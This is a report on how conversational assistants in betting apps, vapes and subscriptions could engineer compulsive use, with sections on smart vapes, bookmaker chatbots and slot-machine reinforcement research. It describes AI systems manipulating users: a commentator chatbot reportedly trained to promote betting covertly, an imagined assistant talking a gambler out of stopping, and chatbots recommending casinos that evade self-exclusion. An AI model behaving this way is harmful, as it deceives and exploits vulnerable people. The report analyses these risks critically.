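# Conversational agents in nicotine, gambling and subscription products and the risk of engineered compulsion

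## What is the concern, and what counts as compulsion?

A company that sells a product people buy or use repeatedly, such as a betting app, an e-cigarette or a subscription, can build a conversational AI assistant into it. If the company also earns more when customers consume more, the assistant may come to push them to consume more than they want. Suppose a man has lost £60 betting on football in one evening and goes to close his betting app. The app's assistant has a name, a record of his losses and months of chat with him about his team. Before the app closes, it sympathises with him about his bad night and offers him a free £5 bet on a late match that starts in Spain in ten minutes. When he types that he ought to stop, the assistant tries to talk him out of it.

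An embedded agent is a conversational assistant that the seller of a product supplies and that customers reach through the product's device, app or account. A bookmaker's poster shows everyone the same words, and a push notification can draw on account data and arrive at a chosen hour, but neither can reply when the customer objects, as an embedded agent can. The agent may also remember earlier conversations, speak through a persona the customer has grown fond of, read a running record of what the customer buys or loses, and use that record to choose when to speak. These features probably differ a good deal in strength. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports mostly null effects from giving a chatbot access to its earlier conversations with each user, even though the users clearly noticed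 the difference.

An app can choose when to send a message without being able to hold a conversation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe messages that Uber's app showed to drivers who tried to log off, such as "Make more money, don't stop now!" or a note that they were $10 short of some arbitrary earnings figure. These messages are precursors of the exit-timed appeal, an emotional message or hook that reaches users when they signal a wish to leave or cancel. A conversational agent can add a second message after the driver has said no.

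### What the seller gains from extra consumption

Consumption-linked revenue is income that rises with each unit used, each bet lost or each month a subscription continues. A company that sells vape cartridges earns money on each one, so it gains when customers puff more and when fewer of them quit. Nicotine use has some physical limit because too much makes people sick. A bookmaker earns from customers' losses, so it gains from more and larger bets, but only if the customers placing them lose on balance. A customer who raises the stake to win back a loss is especially valuable, and the only hard limit on that customer's betting is running out of money.

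A subscription company, by contrast, charges by the month, so an extra hour of use earns it nothing and may add to its computing costs. Its most profitable customer could be someone who has forgotten about the subscription. The company therefore has good reason to make its agent persuasive when customers try to cancel, but it has reason to encourage use only to the extent that use predicts renewal.

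A simple model covers all three kinds of product. Let *x* be the amount of persuasion, for instance the number of prompts each customer gets in a month. Let *Q(x)* be consumption (for a subscription, months retained), *m* the seller's margin on each unit of consumption, and *C(x)* the seller's costs from the complaints, departing customers and penalties that persuasion causes. Profit is *m·Q(x) − C(x)*. Adding persuasion raises profit as long as the margin on the extra consumption exceeds the extra cost, or *m·Q′(x) > C′(x)*. The customer's regret affects this condition only if it leads to a complaint, a closed account or a fine.

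In an invented example, a bookmaker keeps 8% of stakes, and its agent can send each customer several prompts a month, each when the customer is about to leave. Each prompt drives away one in every thousand customers who receive it. A lost customer would have brought in £200 of future profit, so the bookmaker loses an average of 20p per customer each time it sends a prompt. Complaints add 5p to that loss, and expected penalties add another 5p.

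| Exit prompt in the month | Extra stakes per customer | Extra margin | Extra cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £20.00 | £1.60 | £0.30 | Yes |
| Second | £10.00 | £0.80 | £0.30 | Yes |
| Third | £5.00 | £0.40 | £0.30 | Yes |
| Fourth | £2.50 | £0.20 | £0.30 | No |

The bookmaker stops at three prompts and makes a profit of £1.90 per customer a month. That is an average, though, and if 2% of customers do all the extra betting, each of them loses an extra £140 a month. If a regulator raises the expected penalty from 5p to 60p a prompt, only the first prompt is still profitable.

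Real sellers do not know these curves and have to estimate them by experiment. The model also leaves out time, which could increase or reduce what a seller earns, because customers whose use becomes compulsive may keep paying for years, but those who go bankrupt stop paying.

### Liking, habit, dependence and compulsive use

Much heavy consumption is not a problem for anyone. Liking is pleasure in the thing itself, and a person who bets every Saturday for fun may simply like betting. Habit is action that a familiar setting triggers automatically. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, for example, Robinson and Berridge (2024) retell a story from the psychologist Guthrie, who was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid cigarettes when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie had one lit. Physical dependence means that the body has adapted so that stopping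 causes unpleasant withdrawal symptoms.

Compulsive use is repeated use that continues despite harm and the user's own wish to stop or cut down. Engineered compulsion is compulsive use that a product's design causes or worsens, whether or not anyone intended it. A vaper who gets irritable on long train journeys but is happy to keep vaping is dependent, but their use is not compulsive.

Clinicians draw the lines a little differently. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder*, from the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual (DSM-5), list nine signs:

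- needing to stake more for the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- repeated failed efforts to stop or cut back
- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning another day to win back losses
- lying about the extent of it
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk
- relying on others for money

A diagnosis under the American list requires four of its criteria within twelve months, along with significant impairment or distress. CISMeF's *Gambling disorder* reproduces the wording of the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which has three criteria: impaired control, rising priority over the rest of life, and continuing or escalating despite negative consequences. This report defines compulsive use as continuing or escalating despite negative consequences, combined with the failed efforts to stop from the American list.

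The threshold is lower for tobacco. *Assessing Perceptions and Behaviors Related to Vaping Nicotine* lists eleven DSM-5 criteria, and meeting two within a year is enough for a diagnosis. The criteria include craving, using more than intended, failed attempts to cut down and use despite known harm, but also tolerance and withdrawal, so a smoker who has never wanted to quit could qualify on those two alone. DSM-5 also dropped "dependence" as a separate diagnosis, which, according to *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders*, sharpened the difference between a disorder and physiological dependence. Harm is also harder to identify for nicotine. *Can tobacco dependence provide insights into other drug addictions?* points out that people rarely lose a job or a marriage because of smoking, and that the manual does not explain what impairment would mean for a smoker. A diagnosis is therefore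 decent evidence of compulsive use in gambling but rather weaker evidence in vaping.

A seller could see some of this in its own data. The amount a customer spends is a poor guide on its own. The American Psychiatric Association's public guide, *Gambling Disorder*, puts harmful consequences at the core of the condition and notes that people with plenty of money left can have it. *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, whose first author works in the industry, measures preoccupation by hours on the site, days with betting and daily deposits, all of which an operator already holds. A customer's wish to stop is much harder to detect from account records, but the customer may well tell an embedded agent about it. The seller would then have evidence of both halves of the definition.

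The moment of stopping may matter clinically too. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* used data from 4,203 patients seeking treatment and found that restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down was the most central criterion in the network. This criterion concerns attempts to gamble less, which is a bigger step than closing an app for the night, and people seeking treatment are not typical customers. The finding is still a reason to look closely at messages that arrive when someone is trying to leave.

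### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge argue that people can keep doing something they no longer enjoy much because pleasure and motivation run on partly separate brain systems. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never sought food voluntarily, yet their faces showed normal enjoyment when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. On this view, dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, and has little to do with liking. Repeated, intermittent drug use makes the wanting system over-reactive in vulnerable people, and the change can last for years. Wanting can grow even if liking doesn't fall, as in a ten-year study they cite, where drinkers who developed alcohol use disorder reported growing wanting while their liking stayed high and stable.

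Many people relapse months after detoxification, which is hard to explain if they take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. Habit alone does not easily explain how they improvise each day to find money and a dealer. Some theorists deny that addiction is compulsive at all, since addicted people respond to incentives and sometimes resist. Robinson and Berridge accept those observations but propose a "motivational compulsion" that works by distorting choice. A person may resist it many times before giving in once. By that standard, someone who closes the betting app on nine nights out of ten may still be using it compulsively.

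Wanting also comes in spurts, when a cue appears and the reward seems within reach. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving mid-flight but start to feel it as landing approaches. A seller that can choose when to contact a customer could in principle supply the cue. However, the theory was first developed for drugs and was extended to gambling only later, based on brain-imaging evidence that gambling cues trigger similar over-reactions in compulsive gamblers. It remains an open question whether a message from a familiar persona can act as such a cue.

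The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing the distinction in conversation. They altered the internal activations of an open-weight language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same weeks, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Across all versions, 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that this pattern would occur in one more person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

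That is suggestive, but "wanting" here means reported sadness at parting, which is quite different from a cue-triggered urge. The protocol also fixed the number of conversations, so the trial could not show whether those people would have used the model more. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and the warmest put people off, whereas a higher dose of a drug usually deepens dependence. Kirk and colleagues think displacement of healthier activities may describe their results better than addiction does.

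### Persuasion, manipulation and dark patterns

Sellers may persuade, and most people would see nothing wrong with an agent that mentions a discount. Susser and colleagues distinguish persuasion from manipulation by whether the influence is hidden. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's capacity to decide, with arguments or with incentives they can refuse. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. Manipulation is intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision, and it typically exploits a weakness in how that person decides. An influence can be open even if its target doesn't know every psychological detail, as when a smoker can guess roughly why a graphic warning is on the packet. It is hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. The man with the betting app may assume that a friendly assistant mentions the Spanish match because he follows football.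 If software picked the match because customers who are £60 down tend to accept that offer, the influence is hidden.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be open. A father who tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a trip is manipulating her, even if she knows it. A worker who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic colleague to drink, in order to beat her to a promotion, is also manipulating her. Susser and colleagues had already considered both cases and replied that a person who sees the influence has either faced something irresistible, which is coercion, or given in to bad reasons. Klenk also objects that, on their view, the manipulation would end as soon as the victim saw through it, which puts the burden on victims to be alert. He proposes instead that an influence is manipulative if the person using it aims at some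 behaviour and is careless about whether the method reveals to the target any reasons for that behaviour. By this test, notifications that a company sends to raise engagement, without caring whether they are useful to the reader, would count as manipulative.

Klenk concedes that much ordinary selling would also count as manipulation on his account, so he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. That makes his account a poor basis for a prohibition. But it fits automated systems well, because a system that selects messages purely by their effect on betting is careless in exactly his sense, even if the messages contain good reasons. The hidden-influence account is narrower and is hard to apply when an agent has learned a trick that nobody at the company intended. The concern about engineered compulsion does not depend on which account is right, because an open appeal can also keep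 a compulsive gambler betting.

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not make if informed and unhindered. Some are manipulative, such as a pre-ticked box that people overlook. Others, such as a cancellation line that keeps callers on hold for an hour, obstruct users without hiding anything from them.

### Three links that must hold

The case for concern depends on a single product combining an embedded agent, revenue linked to consumption, and something that people are known to use compulsively. Few products do so yet, though smart vapes (e-cigarettes with a screen, games, an app or a wireless connection) come close. The argument is therefore mostly by analogy, using evidence from gambling machines, betting promotions, companion apps and persuasion experiments.

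The agent has to hold attention. Companion apps mainly offer a continuing relationship with an AI character, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence that an agent can do this. But people open those apps to talk, which is not why they open a betting app.

Attention to the agent then has to lead to consumption of the product, and it may not. Someone who spends ten minutes chatting about football isn't betting during that time, and an agent that people enjoy talking to might even compete with the product it is meant to sell.

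Finally, the added consumption has to become compulsive or make an existing compulsion worse, which will not happen for most people. According to Robinson and Berridge, 25–40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and the American Psychiatric Association says the vast majority of gamblers come to no lasting harm. But a seller can profit without affecting most customers. In the invented example, extra betting by 2% of customers was enough to make three prompts a month profitable.

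## Which products on sale already combine talk, tracking and repeat consumption?

In late 2026, the five features that would be worrying in combination are on sale, but mostly in separate products. They are the ability to hold a conversation, a persona that customers might grow fond of, data on what each customer consumes, a reward for consuming, and the ability to take payment. Some vapes track their users and reward them for vaping, but these vapes don't seem to talk. The largest Australian bookmaker has all five features somewhere in its business, though there is no public evidence that it has combined them in one assistant.

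### Smart vapes

The typical smart vape is a disposable e-cigarette with a touchscreen. *Smart Disposable E-cigarettes*, by Galimov, Obaid and Unger, describes nine models found on retailers' websites in November 2024. All nine had games and basic apps such as a calendar and a stopwatch, and they cost about $15 to $25, roughly the same as an ordinary disposable. The Posh Pro Max has speakers and shows notifications from the user's phone. The Swype and the VookBar Cyber Pro track steps and heart rate. None of the nine has a chatbot among its listed features. The Craftbox V-Touch has a microphone for phone calls, so it already has some of the hardware for a spoken assistant, but a language model would probably have to run on the connected phone or on a server. The Swype can't freely browse the internet, according to 404 Media.

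Playing Tetris on a vape gives people a reason to keep holding it. Galimov and colleagues worry that players will then puff more, but they report no measurements of puffing. Other games directly reward vaping. *Digital games on vaping devices could lure more youth to nicotine addiction* (Pittalwala, 2024) describes the URSA Pocket, a refillable vape that two researchers at the University of California, Riverside, found while monitoring the market. In one of its games, users look after a virtual pet and feed it with coins earned by vaping. Another counts puffs and has a leaderboard, and users can post their rankings on social media for a chance to win prizes. The pet is the closest that any of these vapes comes to having an emotional persona. Users may feel responsible for it, even though it can't reply.

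The CDC Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the US public health agency, surveyed young people about smart vapes between February and June 2025. Among those who vape, 42.9% of 13- to 17-year-olds and 36.3% of 18- to 27-year-olds had used a smart vape in the past 30 days (Gromov, 2025, *CDC Foundation Data Snapshot*). These figures are high partly because "smart" covers many features. Users most often reported an indicator for the device's settings (69.7% of the younger group and 68.8% of the older one). Only 26.4% of the younger users and 13.5% of the older ones said that their smart vapes had games. Multiplying the percentages suggests that about 11% of 13- to 17-year-olds who vape, and 5% of 18- to 27-year-olds who do, had recently used a smart vape with games. Some of those games will have been ones like Tetris that don't require puffing, so the share who had to puff to play is probably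 lower still.

Smart vapes are not a fringe product. The two brands that users named most often were Geek Bar and Raz. Both were among the ten best-selling American e-cigarette brands between January and March 2026, according to *Anatomy of Addictive Technology* (2026), a fact sheet from the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. That ranking leaves out online sales and specialist vape shops, where the more unusual devices are likely to be sold.

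### Token rewards and "AI" vapes

In spring 2025, two software engineers in New York built a vape with a virtual pet that survives only if its owner keeps vaping. Domb (2025), in *Vape to save your pet*, reports that they had first planned a device to help people quit, with a pet that would die if its owner vaped. Domb thinks the finished "vape-o-gotchi" may have been something of a joke, and mentions no AI in it. Still, the engineers only had to reverse one rule to turn their planned quitting aid into a device that encourages vaping.

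Puffpaw, which sells nicotine vapes linked to a blockchain, pays its users in crypto tokens. Its Gen2 Pro device records the number of puffs, their duration and the nicotine level, and *Vape to earn* (2026) explains that the companion app uses these to calculate rewards. Puffpaw presents its product as a way to quit, and Protos' *Crypto’s smoking ‘solution’ will likely create more vape addicts* says that it issues tokens when users cut down. UK Addiction Treatment Centres, a treatment provider, told Protos that the games and rewards could have "the complete opposite effect", but offered no trial data to support this opinion.

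One clear weakness of the scheme, though, is that a user can cut down on the Puffpaw device and vape more on another one. Protos reports that a co-founder failed to explain in an interview how the company would deal with this. Another possible weakness is that the company can only measure people who keep using the device, so someone who quits would stop earning unless the app also pays for days without a puff.

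Puffpaw also owns Gudtrip, which sells cannabis vapes in California under the slogan "Every hit earns crypto". DL News' *‘Every hit earns crypto’?* reports that customers get Bitcoin and points, and that a streak of daily check-ins can raise the points by up to 200%. A spokesperson said that the Bitcoin does not depend on how much or how often customers use cannabis, and that the points are only for record-keeping. Cannabis Equipment News' *Cannabis Vape Startup Gives Users Bitcoin for Smoking Weed* quotes a promotional video in which every inhale earns Bitcoin or points "in real time". Both the video and the slogan seem to contradict the spokesperson. Gudtrip also advertises "AI agent tools", which customers can use to invest their rewards.

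The Dr. AIR X, a pod vape from the Chinese manufacturer SKE, is described as "AI-powered" because of its app. Asian Trader's *Memers unveils AI-powered pod vape device* says that users can monitor and control the device through the app, and that AI tailors the experience to help them reduce their nicotine intake and eventually quit. The article doesn't mention any conversation with the user, and a program can adjust settings without a language model.

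Nobody appears to be selling a vape with a language-model companion yet, though a few companies have announced something that might come close:

- PAVA (2024), another Chinese brand, launched what it called an "AI interactive vape" in June 2024, but "interactive" could mean much less than conversation.
- Puffy is a planned vape with an app for "AI-driven coaching" on nicotine reduction. The Grid's *Puffy*, a directory entry, lists the app as still in development.
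- TheVapeLabs has published a design for a "V(AI)pe Agent" that would analyse each user's vaping and give feedback in real time.

The third design goes furthest, because the agent would also raise or lower the user's token rewards. TheVapeLabs is inconsistent about what it would reward. Its *Vape-to-Earn Model* promises more tokens for less nicotine, but its *Core Components* says the agent would encourage improvement without requiring users to vape less, "only to vape smarter". Users would also earn tokens each time they synced their data, and could spend them on vaping products.

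A talking vape could exist without attracting much notice. CDC Foundation's *Researchers Hone New AI Method to Track “Smart” Vapes with Digital Screens* quotes a researcher who counts thousands of e-cigarette devices and more than 60 websites selling them. The project's software can identify devices with screens from product photos and descriptions, but the project did not use it to look for conversational features.

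### Bookmakers' assistants

Conversational agents are much easier to find in gambling. *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), by Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, is the best public inventory of what licensed betting companies have announced. Sportsbet, which has close to half of the country's online betting market, has launched at least three chatbots. One answers members' questions about certain horse races and carries a disclaimer telling them not to rely on it. Another handles customer service and, Sportsbet says, fully resolves more than a third of chat enquiries. The third, launched in 2025, imitates a particular Australian football commentator, and its makers reportedly trained it to promote Sportsbet "subtly". If that report is right, the chatbot fairly clearly exerts the hidden influence that Susser and colleagues call manipulation, since a fan may think he is just chatting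 about football.

Other companies sell or are testing similar tools. Ladbrokes has Form Genius, which answers questions about runners and jockeys. FairPlay Sports Media is testing Teammate, an assistant that suggests bets when users ask about a match, and Sports.AI has an assistant that recommends bets. ACMA also describes AI-generated characters and virtual dealers, some of which can simulate conversation and suggest bets during a game. ACMA doesn't name any operator that uses them, and online casinos are illegal in Australia.

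The bookmakers' tracking and rewards seem to run in separate systems. Sportsbet feeds live customer data into software that decides which content and odds each person sees. Tabcorp, the second-largest company, uses AI to fill its app with new offers for each customer every day, based on their behaviour and interests. ACMA reports no assistant that reads a customer's losses and then picks a bonus to mention in conversation. But building one would take little new technology. ACMA's example of "agentic AI" is a system that monitors users' behaviour to find an audience and then writes a personalised promotion for it.

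A bookmaker could also connect its assistant to software that detects harm. Tabcorp works with Mindway AI, which says its GameScanner product detects at least 87% of the at-risk gamblers that human experts would identify. An assistant with access to those results could avoid mentioning bets to people GameScanner has flagged. ACMA gives no example of an assistant that does this either.

ACMA relied on public information up to December 2025 and warns that some operators are reluctant to disclose how they use AI, so it may give too much weight to the products that companies like to advertise. *The State of AI in Gaming 2026*, from the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, instead surveyed 83 gambling companies around the world. It found that over 80% use generative AI, but that the industry was well behind others in adopting agents that can act on their own.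 Technology, security and product innovation made up nearly half of the AI activity, and marketing uses were less common.

In a second survey by the institute, 113 regulatory executives and staff most often named customer-facing functions as the main place where companies use AI. The regulators may be wrong, since they also admitted to knowing little about what their licensees do. But the companies were describing their own conduct, and they could easily have counted a betting assistant as "product innovation". Almost a third of the companies said they had no established practices for responsible AI, so some may not know in much detail what their own systems do.

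### Subscriptions

By definition, a companion app has most of the three features (talk, tracking and repeat consumption). The conversation is what the subscriber pays for, so chatting can't take time away from the product as it might in a betting app, and the company learns more about the subscriber from each conversation. If the monthly fee is flat, though, longer chats bring in more money only when they lead to renewals.

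Retention chatbots, which customers meet when they try to cancel a subscription, are narrower. They may have little or no persona, and a customer may use one only once. But they talk to people who have just said they want to leave, and the seller can give the chatbot the customer's account history and a discount to offer.

The table shows which features each product has. A dash means there is no public report of the feature, so the product may still have it.

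| Product | Conversation | Persona | Usage data | Reward for use | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URSA Pocket vape | – | Virtual pet | Puff count | Coins, rankings, prizes | – |
| Puffpaw Gen2 Pro vape | – | – | Puffs, duration, nicotine | Tokens, reportedly for cutting down | – |
| Gudtrip cannabis vape | – | – | Use and check-ins | Bitcoin, points | – |
| SKE Dr. AIR X vape | – | – | App monitoring | – | – |
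| Sportsbet racing assistant | Yes | – | Held by the bookmaker | Separate promotions | Through the betting account |
| Sportsbet commentator chatbot | Yes | Football commentator | – | – | – |
| Tabcorp betting app | – | – | Betting behaviour | Daily offers | Through the betting account |
| Typical companion app | Yes | Yes | Conversations | – | Subscription |

### Agents that belong to someone else

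A chatbot can steer people towards gambling even if no bookmaker built it. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a two-week test by the journalism group Investigate Europe. In ten European countries, reporters asked seven general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, for things such as the casinos with the biggest bonuses or sites that don't check customers' ages. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended sites without a European licence.

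The most worrying prompt was a request for the top ten online casinos "not on Gamstop", the British scheme through which people can block themselves from all licensed gambling sites. Someone who asks for this has quite possibly joined the scheme, and so has already tried to stop. All seven chatbots named sites that could get around it. Gemini wrote that offshore casinos outside the equivalent German scheme "offer more freedom". Some replies came with warnings, and Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives, but in Greece ChatGPT had recommended ten casinos, all on the regulator's blacklist.

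The reporters chose the prompts, and in several they practically asked for an unlicensed site, so the three-quarters figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The chatbots also had no betting records, and they answered questions rather than approaching anyone. There is no sign that the casinos paid for the recommendations. Paulo Dimas, who runs the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, blames the training data, because illegal operators flood the internet with promotional pages and the models learn from them. If he is right, a bookmaker's assistant built on a general-purpose model may also repeat some of that sales talk, even if the bookmaker didn't intend it.

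Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can now make purchases for their users. If a user gave such an agent access to a betting account, it could place bets without the user opening the bookmaker's app. Unlike a bookmaker, the agent's maker would not earn more when the user lost, although a commission on purchases could change that. The agent might also help a user who wanted to cut down, if the user told it in the afternoon to refuse any deposit after midnight and it still refused when the user asked at 1 a.m.

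## How do gambling machines sustain play, and which of their mechanisms could a conversation reproduce?

People play slot machines for hours, even though the machines don't talk, have no persona and make no appeal to a player who gets up to leave. Some researchers suspect that they are the most addictive form of gambling available, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a review of 51 studies by Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017). A betting assistant might therefore borrow some of the methods used in slot machines, though several of them depend on speed that a conversation can't match.

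### From the button to the result

A player pays money into the machine, which displays it as credits. The player then chooses a stake and presses a button. The machine contains a random number generator, a program that runs through about 4.3 billion values at roughly 1,000 a second. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, explain that pressing the button selects the value the program has reached, which determines where the reels stop. The spinning is only an animation of a result that already exists. Practice can't improve the next result, and a long run of losses doesn't make a win more likely.

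The house edge is the share of all stakes that the machine keeps on average. Players can't see it, and *PAR Sheets Probabilities and Slot Machine Play* (2012), which draws on manufacturers' design documents, reports that two machines that look identical can pay back very different percentages. Credits also make the stake harder to see. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) studied Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, in which a credit is worth five cents, so the maximum bet of $3.75 appears on the screen as 75. Winnings go into the credit balance, and the player can stake them again without handling cash.

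The next spin is always available. A football bet may take two hours to settle, but slot players spin about once every three to six seconds, which comes to between 600 and 1,200 spins an hour. Their average loss follows from a simple formula:

*expected hourly loss = stake × rounds per hour × house edge*

With a £1 stake and an assumed house edge of 10%, a player loses an average of £60 an hour at 600 spins an hour and £120 at 1,200. Each spin costs an average of 10p, so a player who starts with £50 and keeps staking their returns until the money is gone will get about 500 spins. At the faster speed, that takes 25 minutes. The player might have expected a 10% edge to cost them only £5, but the edge applies to every stake, including returns they stake again.

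### Unpredictable rewards

On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of actions needed for the next reward is unpredictable. Slot machines use a version called a random-ratio schedule, in which every spin has the same chance of winning regardless of earlier results. If that chance is *p*, the first win comes on spin *n* with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p*, and the average wait is *1/p* spins. On a machine that pays on one spin in ten, the average wait is ten spins, but about 12% of the time the first twenty spins all lose.

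Long waits between wins make it hard to tell when a slot machine has stopped being worth playing. If a vending machine that has always worked takes someone's money twice without giving them anything, they will probably stop putting coins in. A slot player who has lost twenty times in a row has seen such streaks end in a win before. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect: behaviour rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after the rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time.

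James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, tested how win frequency and the gap between plays affected persistence in 122 people using a simulated slot machine. The machine paid out on 30% or 70% of plays, with 3 or 10 seconds between plays. Once players had built up £10, the wins stopped without warning, and the researchers counted how often they still chose to gamble over the next 50 rounds. The group with the 30% win rate and 10-second gap kept gambling for longest.

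That result complicates the idea that slower games are safer, although a slow game still has fewer rounds per hour. The result calls for caution because the researchers excluded three people who quit almost as soon as the wins stopped, all of them from the group that turned out to be the most persistent. The game was also profitable for players until the wins stopped, unlike real slot machines.

Researchers have known for decades that unpredictable rewards produce frequent behaviour that is hard to suppress. There is much less direct evidence on how far this explains gambling. *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* describes research in which frequent gamblers took longer than others to stop once wins ceased, but this persistence could be a cause or a result of gambling so often.

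### Near-misses

A near-miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Unlike a basketball shot that almost goes in, a near-miss on a slot machine gives the player no useful information about the next try. Designers can make near-misses more common than they would be by chance by weighting the reels so that jackpot symbols often stop just beside the line that pays.

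The best-known experiment is reported in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). It used a simulated machine with two reels of six pictures each. On some rounds the volunteer chose a picture on the left reel, and on others the computer chose. The right reel then spun, and the volunteer won 50p if it stopped on the chosen picture. It did so on one round in six, and stopped one place away on two rounds in six.

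Forty volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue playing. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near-misses were less pleasant than clear misses but made them want to play more. Near-misses did not have this motivating effect when the computer had chosen. In a second group of 15 people, brain scans showed that near-misses activated some of the same reward areas as wins. The pattern resembles the "wanting" without liking that Robinson and Berridge describe, although reporting a wish to keep playing is very different from compulsion.

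Palmer (2023) replicated part of this in a series of preregistered online experiments, each with about 150 to 170 people, in which a third of spins were near-misses. Participants were again more eager to continue after a near-miss than after a clear miss. They also started the next spin faster and bet more on it. But they rated near-misses as more pleasant than clear misses, the opposite of what Clark and colleagues had found, so it is still unclear why near-misses motivate people.

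It is much less certain that near-misses make people play longer, which would matter most to a casino. In a frequently cited experiment, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays, then removed all wins and near-misses. The groups went on for an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more plays. Pisklak and colleagues point out that the data must have been heavily skewed, so a few very persistent players could have produced the peak at 30%. In the first phase of another well-known study, by Côté and colleagues, a near-miss came before every win. A near-miss therefore meant a 75% chance of winning on the next round, so it made sense to keep playing.

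Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test, in which students played a simple game for small sums. After 300 rounds, the researchers replaced every win with either a near-miss or a more obvious miss. Among the 178 students who played on past that point, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they continued. Pigeons pecking for food showed no clear difference either. However, this kind of test could miss a real effect. In a further experiment with pigeons, even a signal that had reliably predicted food did not make the birds persist once the food stopped. Yong, a co-author, goes further in his thesis and concludes that the near-miss effect is "unlikely to be a real behavioural phenomenon".

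The results outside this laboratory are also mixed. Barton and colleagues found three studies in which near-misses prolonged a session and three in which they didn't affect the number of gambles. In *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, Stange and Dixon (2020) had 138 students play two scratch cards. All of them won $5 and could then spend the full $5 on a third card. Students whose last result was a near-miss rated their urge to gamble at 35 out of 100, compared with 26 for those whose last result was a clear loss. But only 16% of the near-miss group bought the third card, compared with 21% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

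A near-miss therefore probably motivates the player briefly, and perhaps leads to a larger or faster next bet. The evidence that it keeps people at the machine is weak. However, a single near-miss on a scratch card is a small exposure compared with the hundreds a slot player may see in an hour.

### Losses disguised as wins

Older machines had one line of symbols that could pay, but many modern ones let players bet on fifteen or more lines at once. Suppose a player stakes £1.00 by putting 5p on each of 20 lines, and one of the lines pays 40p. The machine flashes, plays a tune and counts up 40p in a box marked "win", even though the player has lost 60p. Dixon and colleagues called this a "loss disguised as a win".

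They obtained the design documents for Lobstermania and worked through all 259 million possible outcomes:

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

The machine plays its winning sounds on about one spin in twenty with one payline, but on about one in three with fifteen, and more than half of those spins are losses. At 1,200 spins an hour with fifteen paylines, a player would hear the sounds about 390 times, including 220 times when they had lost money.

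The researchers then measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 40 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year. The students reacted about as strongly to disguised losses as to real wins, and more strongly to both than to plain losses. They were playing with the researchers' money, which probably weakened their reactions to losing. A designer explained the principle to the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll by saying that "positive reinforcement hides loss."

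Later studies have fairly consistently found that disguised losses lead players to overestimate how often they have won. All five studies on this question in the review by Barton and colleagues found such overestimates, and Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that disguised losses contributed to them in a large online sample. The sound seems to be partly responsible. In an experiment by Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, a negative sound after disguised losses led players to respond to them more as they did to ordinary losses, as measured by how long they paused before the next spin.

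How disguised losses affect the length of play depends on the player. Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling despite financial loss*, assigned 132 experienced gamblers to games with few, moderate or many disguised losses and then put them on an endless losing streak. Higher-risk gamblers kept going longest after the game with a moderate number, while gamblers without problems kept going longest after the game with few, so disguised losses may have discouraged them. But only 24 higher-risk gamblers were spread over the three games, so one or two unusually persistent players could have changed the result.

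Casino records cover far more people, although the players chose their own machines. In data on 17 million plays by 42,669 slot gamblers, players raised their bets after three disguised losses in a row that each returned more than 75% of the stake, but lowered them if each returned less than 25%. The disguise thus seems to work best when the net loss is small. Players also played faster after a run of disguised losses than after a run of plain ones.

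### Absorbed play

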